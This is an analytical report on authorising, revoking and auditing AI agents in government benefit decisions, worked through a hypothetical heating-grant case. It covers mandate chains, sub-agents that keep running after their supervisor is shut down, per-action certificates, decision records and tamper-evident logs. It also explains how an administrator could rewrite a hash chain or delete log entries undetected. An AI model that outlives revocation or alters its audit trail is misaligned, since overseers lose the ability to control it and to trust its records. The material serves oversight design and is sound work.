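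*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that such a chain cannot increase anyone's authority. If each mandate lies within the one above it, the last must lie within the first, however long the chain. The proof assumes that a program checks every link. These checks can be fast, and the paper cites a technical report that tested 5,400 generated chains and took about 0.22 milliseconds per link. Defining a shared vocabulary is harder. A program can check that 200 is less than 400, but somebody has to define whether "read letters" falls within "read application files".

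Sub-agents can together exceed their parent's quota even when each stays within it. For example, if an agent with a daily quota of 40,000 gives two sub-agents 40,000 each, they can spend 80,000 between them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires that the sub-agents' combined budgets stay within the parent's remaining budget, and that the system update the totals in a single step so that two agents can't spend the same money. *Mandato* lists the interaction between quotas and sub-mandates as an open design question. *Bounded Agents* (2026) recommends that the infrastructure, rather than the agent, calculate each narrower scope.

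These designs largely agree, but the field is young. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the position as "a shared design intuition" among a few early sources rather than a consensus.

### Revoking a mandate and approving an action later

To revoke a mandate, the principal or a supervisor signs a revocation that names it. The system sends the revocation to every enforcement point and logs it. An enforcement point blocks all calls if it has not received fresh revocation data within a set time limit. If the agency sets the limit at five minutes and a revocation fails to arrive, an agent could keep making payments for up to five minutes after its mandate ended. With a limit of ten seconds, a brief network fault would stop every payment.

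Revocation must also apply to sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report for Australia's industry department, warns that an organisation may shut down a supervising agent while the agents it launched keep running unnoticed. The report recommends checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after delays and handoffs. A system that checks the whole chain of authority on every call would block the next payment those agents attempt, but they could still keep running.

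*Mandato* also provides for ratification, in which a principal later approves an action that the system denied or escalated. Suppose the agent tries to pay a valid grant at 19:04 and the system denies the call because of the time. The head of grants can ratify the payment the next morning, and the log keeps the denial and adds a signed entry for the ratification. Someone must still make the payment before the household gets any money. The head of grants could not ratify the payment of 800, because the statute allows only 400.

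### Facts that the agent cannot supply itself

The agency could tighten permission 2 by requiring an income below 1,500. But the agent itself enters the income, so if it misreads 1,930 as 1,430, the call will pass. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that outside bodies sign the facts that matter, much as a pharmacist relies on a doctor's licence and a patient's record without examining how the doctor reasoned. The process has four steps:

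1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. A central program, the hub, issues a random identifier for that action and lists the facts it requires.
2. The agent asks an independent source for each fact. The source signs the fact together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent passes the signed statements to the hub, which checks the signatures, the identifier and the expiry times, and makes sure that no statement is missing.
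4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the facts. If they satisfy it, the hub carries out the action or issues a narrow permission for it. Otherwise it refuses.

In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, the policy lets an agent release new software only with proof from three sources that the tests passed and covered at least 80 percent of the code, that two reviewers approved the software, and that a scan found no serious security flaws. In another, an agent needs a clear drug-interaction check and a valid licence, among other things, to prescribe a controlled drug.

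For the heating grant, the tax office could provide a signed statement of last month's income, and the electricity supplier could provide one confirming that it had threatened disconnection. The agent could not forge either statement or reuse one from a neighbour's application. This would catch the misread income. But the hub refuses whenever a statement is missing, so the household with the empty oil tank would still need an officer.

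A source could still sign a false statement, and a true fact can change before its statement expires. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that the hub will faithfully enforce a bad policy. Robodebt would have passed this kind of check. The tax office could have signed a true statement of each person's annual income, and a policy that divided that income by 26 would still have produced false debts.

### A certificate for each action

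Some actions need more scrutiny than others. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, propose a system for agents that manage computer infrastructure, for instance by restarting servers or changing firewalls. The agent holds no credentials and can only make proposals. The system turns each proposal into a structured description of the action and gives it a score:

R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

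B stands for how much the action affects, P for the extra privileges it needs, D for the sensitivity of the data, I for how hard it is to undo, and U for uncertainty about the evidence. The Greek letters are weights that engineers set by replaying past incidents. The score and the organisation's policy place the action on one of six levels. A simple restart needs only an automatic policy check, a firewall change needs automated reviewers and human signatures, and no agent may delete audit logs.

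If a proposal passes, a component called the airlock signs a certificate for that one action. The certificate includes the policy version, an expiry time and a hash of the evidence. A second component, the broker, holds the credentials. Just before acting, it checks that nobody has revoked the certificate and that the situation has not changed too much since the airlock approved the action.

This last check would be useful for the heating grant. Suppose an official confirms a refusal on Monday, and the household uploads a disconnection letter before the agency issues the refusal on Tuesday. A mandate that restricts only the tool and the values would let the refusal go out. With the check, the broker could detect that the evidence had changed and stop it.

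Unlike the proxy in *Mandato*, the airlock lets AI models influence the authorisation. Some of the automated reviewers are models, and each signs its vote. Fixed code counts the votes and applies any veto, so no reviewer can act alone. However, the same proposal might pass one day and fail the next. Models with similar training could also make the same mistake, as He and Yu note.

### Mandates as part of a legal register

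*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a design that starts from the law instead of the software. An independent register would tie every AI agent to a person or company accountable for it. Each agent would act under an Agent Workforce Mandate, a signed document that sets out its scope, whom it must consult and how its authority ends. Other documents, such as contracts between organisations, could add limits. A program called the legal interlock would check each action against these documents and return one of four answers: allow, deny, escalate or forward. "Forward" would send the question to a system with current information about the agent's legal status.

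Blycha and colleagues are inconsistent about actions outside the mandate. In their description of the mandate, such an action generally goes to a responsible person, but in their payment example the interlock refuses it. Deny by default would stop the payment of 800, while escalation would send it to an official who might approve it even though the statute forbids it.

The architecture can handle open-ended terms better than a list of numeric limits can. A drafter writes a standard in ordinary language and may pair it with a rule in code, which need not mean the same thing. In one example, an agent must act "as a good agent", and the paired code makes it check in for instructions five times a day. The code governs what the agent can do when it acts, but the ordinary language normally prevails in a later dispute. A person or a model can also assess an action against the wording, but by default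 that assessment is only advisory.

Two companies can agree to such a pairing because they write their own contract, but the heating agency can't decide on its own that a line of code will stand in for "severe hardship", since parliament chose those words. If the code is too narrow, a household may have to win an appeal to have parliament's wording applied instead.

Blycha and colleagues also expect a learning component to study past escalations. It could block actions or send more of them to a person, but never expand the agent's authority. That is a sensible precaution for a bank, but in a welfare agency blocking a payment also does harm, so the agency would have to check whether the component was gradually making the grant harder to get.

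### What the designs have measured

| Design | What must be in place before the agent acts | Can a model influence the authorisation? | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mandato* | A signed mandate that covers the call | No | None yet, but a plan with targets |
| Salfeld-Nebgen | Signed facts from independent sources | Not in the policy check | None, but a public proof of concept |
| He and Yu | A certificate for this action | Yes, through reviewers' votes | Tests on one workstation |
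| Blycha and colleagues | Legal documents that allow the action | Yes, where the documents provide for it | Simulations under way, no results yet |

Of the four, only He and Yu report measurements of their own design. Three engineers labelled 500 proposed actions with the correct outcome, and the prototype processed the set five times, making 2,500 attempts. The median time was 1.84 milliseconds for the simplest checks and 185 milliseconds for those with automated reviewers. The system chose the same level of scrutiny as the engineers 96.8 percent of the time and cut human approvals by 68.2 percent compared with sending every action to a person.

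The system also admitted unsafe actions at a rate of 0.4 percent. At that rate, an agency that takes 100,000 actions a year would admit 400 unsafe ones. But the figure does not reliably predict the rate at a real agency, because the test repeated the same 500 actions, simulated the systems they would have changed, and did not involve benefits. The timings are more useful, since they suggest that signing and checking certificates need not slow an agent down much.

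*Mandato* proposes an evaluation with targets that the system could miss. For 95 percent of automatic calls, the check should add no more than 5 percent to the typical time a tool takes. The log should capture every call, even when the researchers deliberately crash parts of the system. The researchers would also measure how long officials take to confirm a call, how often officials abandon one, and how many of an organisation's real limits cannot be expressed in the system's small vocabulary. This last count may matter most to an agency, because someone may put the limits that cannot be expressed back into code.

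There is some evidence that fixed rules outside a model can improve its behaviour. Blycha and colleagues cite a Flinders University study of four models that gave public-sector advice in two Australian states. Across about 12,600 responses, a layer of fixed checks improved every model. But the models only answered questions, and the researchers excluded agents from their recommendations.

### Whether signing a mandate delegates a legal power

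*Mandato* takes its name and structure from the contract of mandate in the Italian Civil Code, under which one person acts in another's name. The paper presents signing the file as a legal act of delegation, but calls this "an alignment claim, not settled doctrine" and leaves the question to legal scholars and the courts.

The claim has an obvious weakness, because a contract needs two parties and software can't be one of them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) makes the same point about agency in common law, the tradition of England and the United States, because a program does not agree to act under the principal's control as a human agent does. Blycha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and make the AI agent the subject of its mandate, which is signed by the people responsible for the agent. There has been less work on civil law, Italy's tradition. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026)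 observes that proposals to apply agency law to AI rely heavily on common law and leave out other systems.

Public law adds a second obstacle. A company can usually choose who acts for it, but parliament gave the heating agency its power on certain terms. A signed mandate can't make the AI agent an officer or give the agency permission it lacks to automate payments.

It is safer to treat the mandate as the agency's own decision to use a system. Where a law permits automation, it may require such a decision. The mandate could record the arrangement that Australia's section 6A calls for, or form part of a Finnish deployment decision. The AI agent then does not need to accept a power, but the person who signed must have had the authority to approve the system, and the law must have allowed the system to do what the mandate permits.

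The eight fields in *Mandato* identify the head of grants, but not the delegation that lets the head of grants sign or the section of the statute that permits automated payments. The agency should add both so that the mandate can be traced to the statute. The design by Blycha and colleagues comes closer, since its documents can refer to legislation and the interlock records which version of each provision it applied.

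Revocation raises a similar problem. In private law, as Blycha and colleagues explain, a principal who has presented someone as authorised may remain bound to an outsider who deals with that person in good faith and hasn't heard that the authority has ended. Cancelling a mandate at 10:00 might therefore not settle whether a promise the agent makes at 10:01 is binding. A public agency could also argue that it cannot be bound to pay 800 when the statute never let it pay more than 400. A household that relied on the promise could then end up in much the same position as Joseph Pintarich.

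### Authority and judgement

According to *Mandato*, the limits in a mandate "bound *authority*, not *judgment*". For example, in the second of the three calls, the agent overlooked the threat in the disconnection letter and asked to refuse the household. The agent was entitled to ask, and the system was right to escalate the call. If the official then confirms the refusal without opening the letter, every action will be within the mandate, but the refusal will contradict the agency's own hardship rule. To discover the mistake, an auditor would need the letter, the rule and the official's reason for confirming, and the mandate contains none of them.

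## What a decision record must contain and who may see it

An agency has to choose what to store about each case before it knows what anyone will dispute. It can list the questions an appeal body would ask, then choose the fields needed to answer them.

### A record for the refused heating grant

Suppose the household with the disconnection letter appeals the refusal of its application, HG-2057. The table shows a sample record with invented details and, for each field, the question the appeal body could not answer without it.

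| Field | Entry for HG-2057 | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and delegation | Section 4(1)(b); delegation 12, in force from 3 February, which lets grants officers decide applications | Did this officer have the power to refuse on that day? |
| Policy version | Rule 3, version 2, in force from 11 March, with the hash of the rule table | Which test for severe hardship applied? |
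| Model version and settings | Versions of the model and prompt, the settings, and mandate 7 | Which other cases did the same system handle? |
| Inputs and sources | Form, payslip for March showing 1,430, and a two-page letter from the electricity supplier, all uploaded by the household on 9 April | Did the agency have the letter when it refused? |
| Output | "The papers do not show severe hardship. Propose refusal." | What did the agent contribute? |
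| Tool calls | Opened the form, the payslip and page 1 of the letter; requested a refusal at 10:33 | Did the agent read the whole letter? |
| Human action and reasons | Officer 114 opened the form only and confirmed at 10:42 on 14 April; reason given: "No evidence of hardship" | Who refused the grant, and on what ground? |
| Notice | Letter of 15 April with the reason, the agent's role and a 30-day limit for appeals | Did the household know what it could challenge, and by when? |

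The letter's threat of disconnection was on page 2, but the agent's file reader returned only page 1, and the officer never opened the letter. Under version 2 of rule 3, a written threat counts as severe hardship, so the refusal broke the agency's policy.

Without the tool calls in the record, the appeal body could still see that the letter was in the file and that the refusal was wrong. But the agency couldn't tell whether the model had misread the threat or never received it. The agency could address a misreading with a better prompt or model, but if the page was missing, it would have to repair the file reader and find every other letter the reader had cut short.

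The outcome of an appeal could depend on which version of the policy applied. Suppose version 1 of rule 3 had counted only households already cut off. If the record gave no version, the agency could defend the refusal under a test it had stopped using a month earlier, and the household would have trouble proving that the test no longer applied.

Some fields can point to a document stored elsewhere. Thousands of cases share one rule table, so each record needs only the table's version and hash, as long as the agency keeps the old table. But each record needs its own copy of the facts about the household. If it only links to live income data and someone later changes 1,430 to 1,930, the file will appear to support a refusal on income, a ground that nobody considered in April.

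The agency should also store the agent's output as the officer saw it. Running the case again might produce a different answer, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old model by the time of the appeal. If the agency asks a model to explain the refusal six months later, the model will write a new account, which is not evidence of how the agency made the decision.

When the agent pays a grant on its own, the agency should write "none" under human action, because a blank could also mean that an official reviewed the case and the software failed to log it. The legal basis must also include the provision that allows automated payments.

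### Which official rules ask for the legal basis

| Rules | Link to legislation | What else the agency should record | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The impact assessment asks for one, for the decision and its key steps | Recommendations, overrides, versions, the authorised decision-maker | Departments must complete and publish the assessment, but may answer "no" |
| Australia's AI technical standard | Only the authority for changing the system | System version, changes and the reasons for them | Auditability is mandatory, these contents are optional |
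| EU AI Act | None | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | Applies to benefits systems from 2 December 2027 |
| US federal AI and records rules | None specific to AI | No fixed list; it depends on how the agency uses the material | Binds agencies |

Canada comes closest to requiring the whole chain. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client, so it would apply to an agent that only proposes refusals. Its 2023 text requires departments to document these systems' decisions but does not list the fields a record must contain.

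The fields appear in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that a department must complete and publish before it puts a system into use. One question in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) is whether the project needs new policy or legal authority, and why. Another, in the section on procedural fairness, is whether the audit trail contains the information to "trace the chain of legislative authority" for the decision and its key decision points. A follow-up question is whether the department has linked every key decision point in the system's logic to the relevant legislation, policy or procedure.

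The same section includes questions about whether the audit trail identifies the exact version behind each decision, the authorised decision-maker and every recommendation the system made. Another question is whether the department logs overrides by officials. The record for HG-2057 would support a "yes" to each. None of the questions directly covers which documents an agent opened before producing its output, which was where the heating case went wrong.

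A department can, however, answer "no" and still proceed. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* assigns up to 169 points to 65 questions about risk and up to 77 points to 41 questions about mitigation. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points gets 15 percent off its risk score. A system with 90 risk points scores 53 percent, which is Level III, or high impact. The deduction lowers it to 76.5 points, or 45 percent, which is Level II. The department can miss 15 mitigation points and still get the deduction. The audit-trail questions belong to a group of 37 questions worth 67 points in total, so a "no" on legislative authority is unlikely to keep the system from dropping to the lower level.

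The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but it can understate the risk on risk questions. A department that never checked whether it needs new legal authority can score the same as one that checked and found that it doesn't.

Two other steps partly make up for this. Departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, and the tool's instructions mention confirming that the program has the authority it needs. From Level II upwards, outside experts must also review the system before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) suggests giving reviewers the audit trails and information on policy and legal authorities, so a competent reviewer could catch an unsupported "yes".

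Australia's technical standard for government AI requires "end-to-end auditability". The Australian Government's *Statement 4* lists what this "may include", such as recording who modified a system, under what authority and for what reason. That field would help an auditor identify who installed a new income limit four days late. But it covers only the authority to change the software, so an agency could complete it without recording any power to refuse a grant. The list also mentions "enabling or disabling" the capture of inputs and outputs, so an agency could switch off two of the fields the household would need most. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's checklist is closer to what an appeal body needs, because it covers whether the audit trail starts from the legislation.

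The EU's AI Act treats AI largely as a product that must be safe. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the heating agent would be one. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to log certain events automatically. These are events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to monitoring by the organisation using the system.

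Article 12 requires specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for a system that refuses heating grants, so that system's log could comply without mentioning section 4, delegation 12 or rule 3. *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* notes that the Act does not directly address the legal basis that automated administrative decisions require. National laws on automation still govern that question.

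These duties also take effect later than many older guides suggest. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the heating agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, found that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

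The main US policy on agencies' use of AI is a memo from the White House budget office, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). In it, Vought asks agencies to plan for "data traceability", which he defines as the ability to track and audit datasets. An agency could therefore trace every dataset behind its model without being able to trace a refusal to a statute.

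The memo is stricter about "high-impact" AI, which the National Law Review describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, agencies had 365 days to document compliance and must disclose any waivers. But the memo creates no rights for the public, so a household could not win a case just by showing that the agency ignored it.

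The duty to keep evidence comes from the Federal Records Act, an older law that requires agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions. In August 2026, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explained how the Act applies to prompts, outputs and audit trails. Whether this material is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, for instance whether officials rely on it in a decision, circulate it or save it in an agency system. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record.

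The agent's proposal on HG-2057 would probably qualify as a federal record, because the officer relied on it. It is less clear whether the list of pages the file reader opened would qualify. The National Archives states that retaining an audit trail inside an AI system does not by itself make it a federal record, though it becomes one if the agency captures it for an investigation. An agency might therefore feel free to delete the trail before anyone knows there is something to investigate. A cautious agency would treat the tool calls as part of the case file from the start, since they may be needed to protect the household's legal rights.

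### Public registers and their gaps

Unlike a decision record, which covers one case, a public register lists systems. The register matters to the household because it can't ask for an agent's tool calls without knowing that the agent exists. Canadian departments must publish their assessments on the government's open data portal, and US agencies must update an inventory of their AI uses every year. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, which gives the EU's duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, forbids public authorities to use a system that is missing from the EU database. This is stronger than a duty to publish because an agency that forgets to register a system must stop using it.

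Most evidence on whether agencies comply comes from counting entries. The UK made its algorithmic transparency standard mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records were online in January 2025. The OAIC's check of Australian agencies' websites, described earlier, also suggests that compliance is incomplete.

Nearly half of Canada's published assessments concerned systems at the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. That department may automate more than others, or the others may publish less. IT departments wrote many of the early assessments, and a Canadian official quoted in that paper suggested that technical staff without a legal background may be poorly placed to complete them. Such staff could easily get the question on legislative authority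 wrong.

A good entry can still be valuable, like the assessment that disclosed how Canada's visitor visa system divides work with officers. But a department that answers "yes" to the audit-trail question is describing its own system. To check that answer, an auditor could pick 50 refusals at random and try to fill in the eight fields for each from the department's files. If the delegation were missing for 12 of them, the department could publish that figure and fix the fault.

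### What each reader may see

| Reader | What they need | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The household | Its own data, the test, the agent's role, the reasons and the route of appeal | Other people's data, security details, some trade secrets |
| An ombudsman | The full record, and similar cases | The limits of its legal powers |
| An auditor | Full records for a sample, old versions, and a way to test the system | Confidentiality outside the audit |
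| A court | Everything that bears on the dispute | Conditions on who may read secret material |
| The public | The legal basis, the rules, and counts of refusals and overrides | No individual files |

People affected by a decision usually get an explanation before they get a record. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* lets a person harmed by a decision based on high-risk AI obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is narrower than a right to see the log. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, 16 months before the logging duties begin, so a household may ask for an explanation of a refusal that the Act did not yet require anyone to log. The agency might reply that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply.

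For systems above the lowest impact level, Canada's directive requires the department to send an explanation with every decision that denies a benefit or service, even if the client hasn't requested one. The explanation must describe the system's role, the client's data and where they came from, the criteria, the output and the main factors behind the decision. If the heating agency had written "letter from electricity supplier, page 1" under data, the household could have noticed that a page was missing.

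Neither right expressly covers the delegation, so a household may never learn whether officer 114 had the power to refuse it. The agency can easily solve this by naming the section of the statute and the officer's position in the refusal letter. It need not name the officer, since doing so could expose staff to harassment.

An ombudsman or auditor needs to see similar cases as well. One truncated letter looks like an accident, but 300 would show that the file-reading software had been failing since its last update. Ombudsmen and auditors also need the officer's activity log, which the agency may reasonably keep from the public. If anyone could look up how many seconds an officer spent on each file, staff would learn to leave files open, and the figure would no longer be good evidence of human judgement.

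### Trade secrets and contract terms

Suppliers often argue that their prompts, models or scoring methods are trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this argument in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a person a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that data protection law entitles the person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

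That procedure would also suit the heating agency, because a judge could read the whole prompt and release only the sentences that affected the household. The case for keeping rule 3 secret is weak anyway. A supplier may have a genuine interest in protecting how its model works, but the test for severe hardship is public policy, whoever wrote it into the prompt.

An agency can disclose only what its contract lets it obtain. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires departments that use proprietary software to receive and safeguard every released version. The government must also keep the right to access and test the system for an audit, investigation or court case, and to authorise outsiders to do so. US policy gives agencies less support. Vought recommends contracts that keep sufficient rights to government data and avoid dependence on one vendor, but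 does not mention decision logs specifically.

Canada's rule fits software that a department installs. It is harder to apply to a language model in a supplier's cloud, because few suppliers will hand over each version of a model they sell to everyone. The heating agency could ask instead for terms that protect the record:

- The supplier writes prompts, outputs and tool calls to storage that the agency controls, in a format it can read without the supplier's software.
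- The supplier gives notice before it changes or withdraws a model, and leaves the old version available long enough for the agency to test disputed cases.
- The supplier cooperates with auditors and courts, and hands over any remaining logs when the contract ends.

The first term affects what the law will require. Article 26 of the AI Act requires an agency to keep automatically generated logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 19, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, limits the provider's duty in the same way. If the agency leaves all its logs with the supplier, it may have none to keep under Article 26, and it will depend on the supplier when the household appeals.

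### How long to keep the record

Articles 19 and 26 both set a minimum of six months for keeping logs, unless other law provides otherwise, with a longer period where the system's purpose calls for it. Six months is short for disputes with government. The judge in the humanities grants case ruled 13 months after the cancellations, and Robodebt had run for about four years before the Federal Court declared one of its debts invalid. If an agency deleted its logs after the minimum period, the evidence on HG-2057 would be gone in mid-October, perhaps before the household found an adviser.

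US rules create a different gap. The National Archives lets agencies destroy "transitory" records as soon as they have no further use for them. These are records that agencies need for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation. Agencies may also destroy "intermediary" records once they have created the later record that draws on them. If the AI agent drafts the reason for a refusal for the officer to edit, an agency might class the draft as intermediary and delete it when the letter goes out. Nobody could then compare the draft with the letter to see what, if anything, the officer changed.

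A leak of the household's papers would expose its address, its debts and possibly details of an illness, and the GDPR forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than necessary. The agency can reduce the conflict between privacy and later review by setting different retention periods for different fields. It could keep the legal basis, versions, output, tool calls and reasons until the last date for an appeal or audit, restrict access to the household's papers once the ordinary appeal period ends, and suspend all deletion when someone complains.

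Keeping only a hash of the letter is a poor substitute for keeping the letter. The household could use the hash to prove that it had uploaded a particular file, but only if it still had that exact file, because a new scan of the same page would produce a different hash. If the household had lost the file, nobody could recover the letter's contents from the hash.

### Computer evidence after Horizon

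Once a record reaches a court, the judge has to decide how far to trust the computer that produced it. British courts too readily trusted Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran the branches for theft and false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with the system.

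For much of that time, courts presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it had not. This presumption replaced a 1984 provision that had required prosecutors who relied on computer records to show that the machine had been working properly. Parliament repealed the provision with effect from 2000, on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law.

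In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. Because of the presumption, defendants had needed evidence of a fault to challenge the accounts, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs. A household whose letter the agent cut short would have a similar problem, because only the agency and its supplier can see the file reader's earlier failures.

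The Law Commission had a real problem to solve, because few witnesses can certify that a large network had no faults on a given day. Guilty defendants could exploit the old rule by demanding such proof for a routine till receipt or breath test. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. The ministry suggested treating software-generated evidence differently from ordinary digital material such as text messages and photographs.

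Some lawyers and computer scientists have proposed a compromise in which anyone relying on a computer would first disclose its known faults, its history of changes and who had access to it. That would work well for decision records. The heating agency would hand over the list of known errors in its file reader along with the file on HG-2057, so the household would not have to guess what to ask for. This would take little extra work for an agency that already logs its changes, and an agency that doesn't log them should find it harder to rely on its records.

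The presumption has a further weakness when applied to language models. Horizon's false shortfalls were malfunctions, at least in principle, because an accounting program that adds up wrongly is broken. But a language model can run as its developer intended and still overlook a threat on page 2, so proof that the system was "working properly" is weak evidence that its conclusion was right. A court should check the agent's output against the letter, as it would check an official's opinion. The times and tool calls are closer to the machine readings that the presumption was meant for, and a court can give them more weight if the agency shows that nobody has altered them.

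## Showing that a log is complete and unaltered

A log has integrity if nobody has changed an entry since the system wrote it, and it is complete if it contains every event that it should. According to the log, officer 114 opened only the form before confirming the refusal of HG-2057, which is awkward for the agency once the household appeals. Someone with access to the log could damage its integrity by changing "the form only" to "the form and the letter". The software might also have left the entry out on the day, which would make the log incomplete. Cryptography protects integrity well but does much less for completeness, because a hash or a signature can cover only an entry that exists.

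### A chain of three records

A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect a later change or deletion. The simplest kind is a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the record before it. Ojewale and colleagues built one for their audit trail. Their first record has the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. A checking program recalculates every hash and reports the first mismatch. The table shows a hash chain for three events of 14 April, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

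| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HG-2041: paid 400 | GENESIS | 4b7e |
| 2 | HG-2057: refusal confirmed, officer opened the form only | 4b7e | 91c2 |
| 3 | HG-2063: payment of 800 denied | 91c2 | e05a |

Suppose someone edits record 2 so that the officer appears to have opened the letter too. The hash of the edited record is 3fd8, but the log still has 91c2, so the check fails at record 2. The forger can replace 91c2 with 3fd8, but record 3 still has 91c2 as the previous hash, so the check fails there instead. If the forger then updates record 3, its hash becomes 7a16, every link matches and the check passes.

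Only someone who had noted e05a before the edit could detect the forgery. A longer chain is hardly safer, since an ordinary computer can recalculate a million short records in seconds. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, acknowledges this limit in its own log. The chain reveals accidental damage and edits by people without full control, but an administrator can rewrite it from any point. Mixing a secret key into each hash would stop a forger who can edit the file but lacks the key, though a cloud administrator may have both the key and permission to edit the file.

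An administrator can also delete records from the end of the log. If the administrator deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and the log looks as if record 3 never existed. The checker therefore needs the latest hash and the number of records from an independent source.

### Merkle trees

Checking one old record in a hash chain means recalculating every later link, which takes data from every later record. A Merkle tree requires much less data and calculation. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, uses one for public logs of website certificates, the files that let a browser check that it has reached the real site. Site owners can search the logs for certificates that someone issued in their name without permission.

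For a log of four records, the tree takes three steps:

1. Hash each record, giving a, b, c and d.
2. Hash a and b together to get g, and c and d together to get h.
3. Hash g and h together to get a single hash, the root.

A change to any record changes the root. To show the household that record 2 is in the log, the agency sends the record and the hashes a and h. The household hashes the record to get b, combines a with b to get g, and combines g with h to get the root. If the result matches the root that an independent party holds, the record was in the log. This check, called an inclusion proof, doesn't require the agency to hand over anyone else's record.

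Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records has 20 levels of pairing, so an inclusion proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof compares the roots from two dates and shows that the newer log still contains all the older records, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log had four records on Monday and seven on Friday. The agency supplies one hash that covers records 5 to 7. The auditor combines it with Monday's root and should get Friday's root. If someone had changed record 2 after Monday, the agency could not feasibly find a hash that passed this check. Some pairs of sizes need more hashes. For example, going from three records to seven takes four. Laurie and colleagues give an upper bound, which is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, for a log of 1,048,576 records.

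### Timestamps, witnesses and the gap before a checkpoint

Chains and trees both depend on someone outside the agency and the cloud company holding a hash. A timestamping authority can fill this role. The agency sends it the latest root, and the authority adds the time, signs the result and returns it. If the agency did this at 11:00 on 14 April, an administrator who rewrote record 2 in June could not produce a matching timestamp from April. The timestamp proves that the record existed by 11:00, but the record may have been false when the system wrote it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) limits its own claims in the same way, and adds that if one organisation runs both the system and the tamper-evident log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation.

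An agency could also keep two logs, show one to the auditor and the other to the household, and get genuine timestamps for both. Laurie and colleagues warn that their design has this weakness and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. *Fortress* (2026) describes the two usual remedies. The operator can publish every root on a board that all readers trust, or the readers can compare the roots they received. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, found that comparing roots could protect the ordinary reader and still let a dishonest log operator deceive the monitor, the party that searches the log for suspicious entries.

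A witness is an independent organisation that keeps the last root it saw and asks for a consistency proof before it signs the next root. The ombudsman and the national archives could do this for the heating agency. Each would store little more than one root and the number of records, and neither would see any household's file. If readers accepted only roots with both signatures, the agency could not maintain two versions of the log unless both witnesses signed a root without a valid consistency proof.

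A checkpoint is a root that the operator signs and sends out. If the heating agency issues one every hour, the refusal that officer 114 confirmed at 10:42 has no outside protection until 11:00. In those 18 minutes an administrator could delete the entry, renumber the ones after it and still issue a valid checkpoint. Certificate logs reduce this risk by giving the submitter a signed receipt in which the operator promises to add the entry within a fixed time. Anyone who holds the receipt can later demand an inclusion proof. The agency could put such a receipt on every refusal letter, which would give the household evidence against the agency if the entry turned out to be missing.

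### Events that never reached the log

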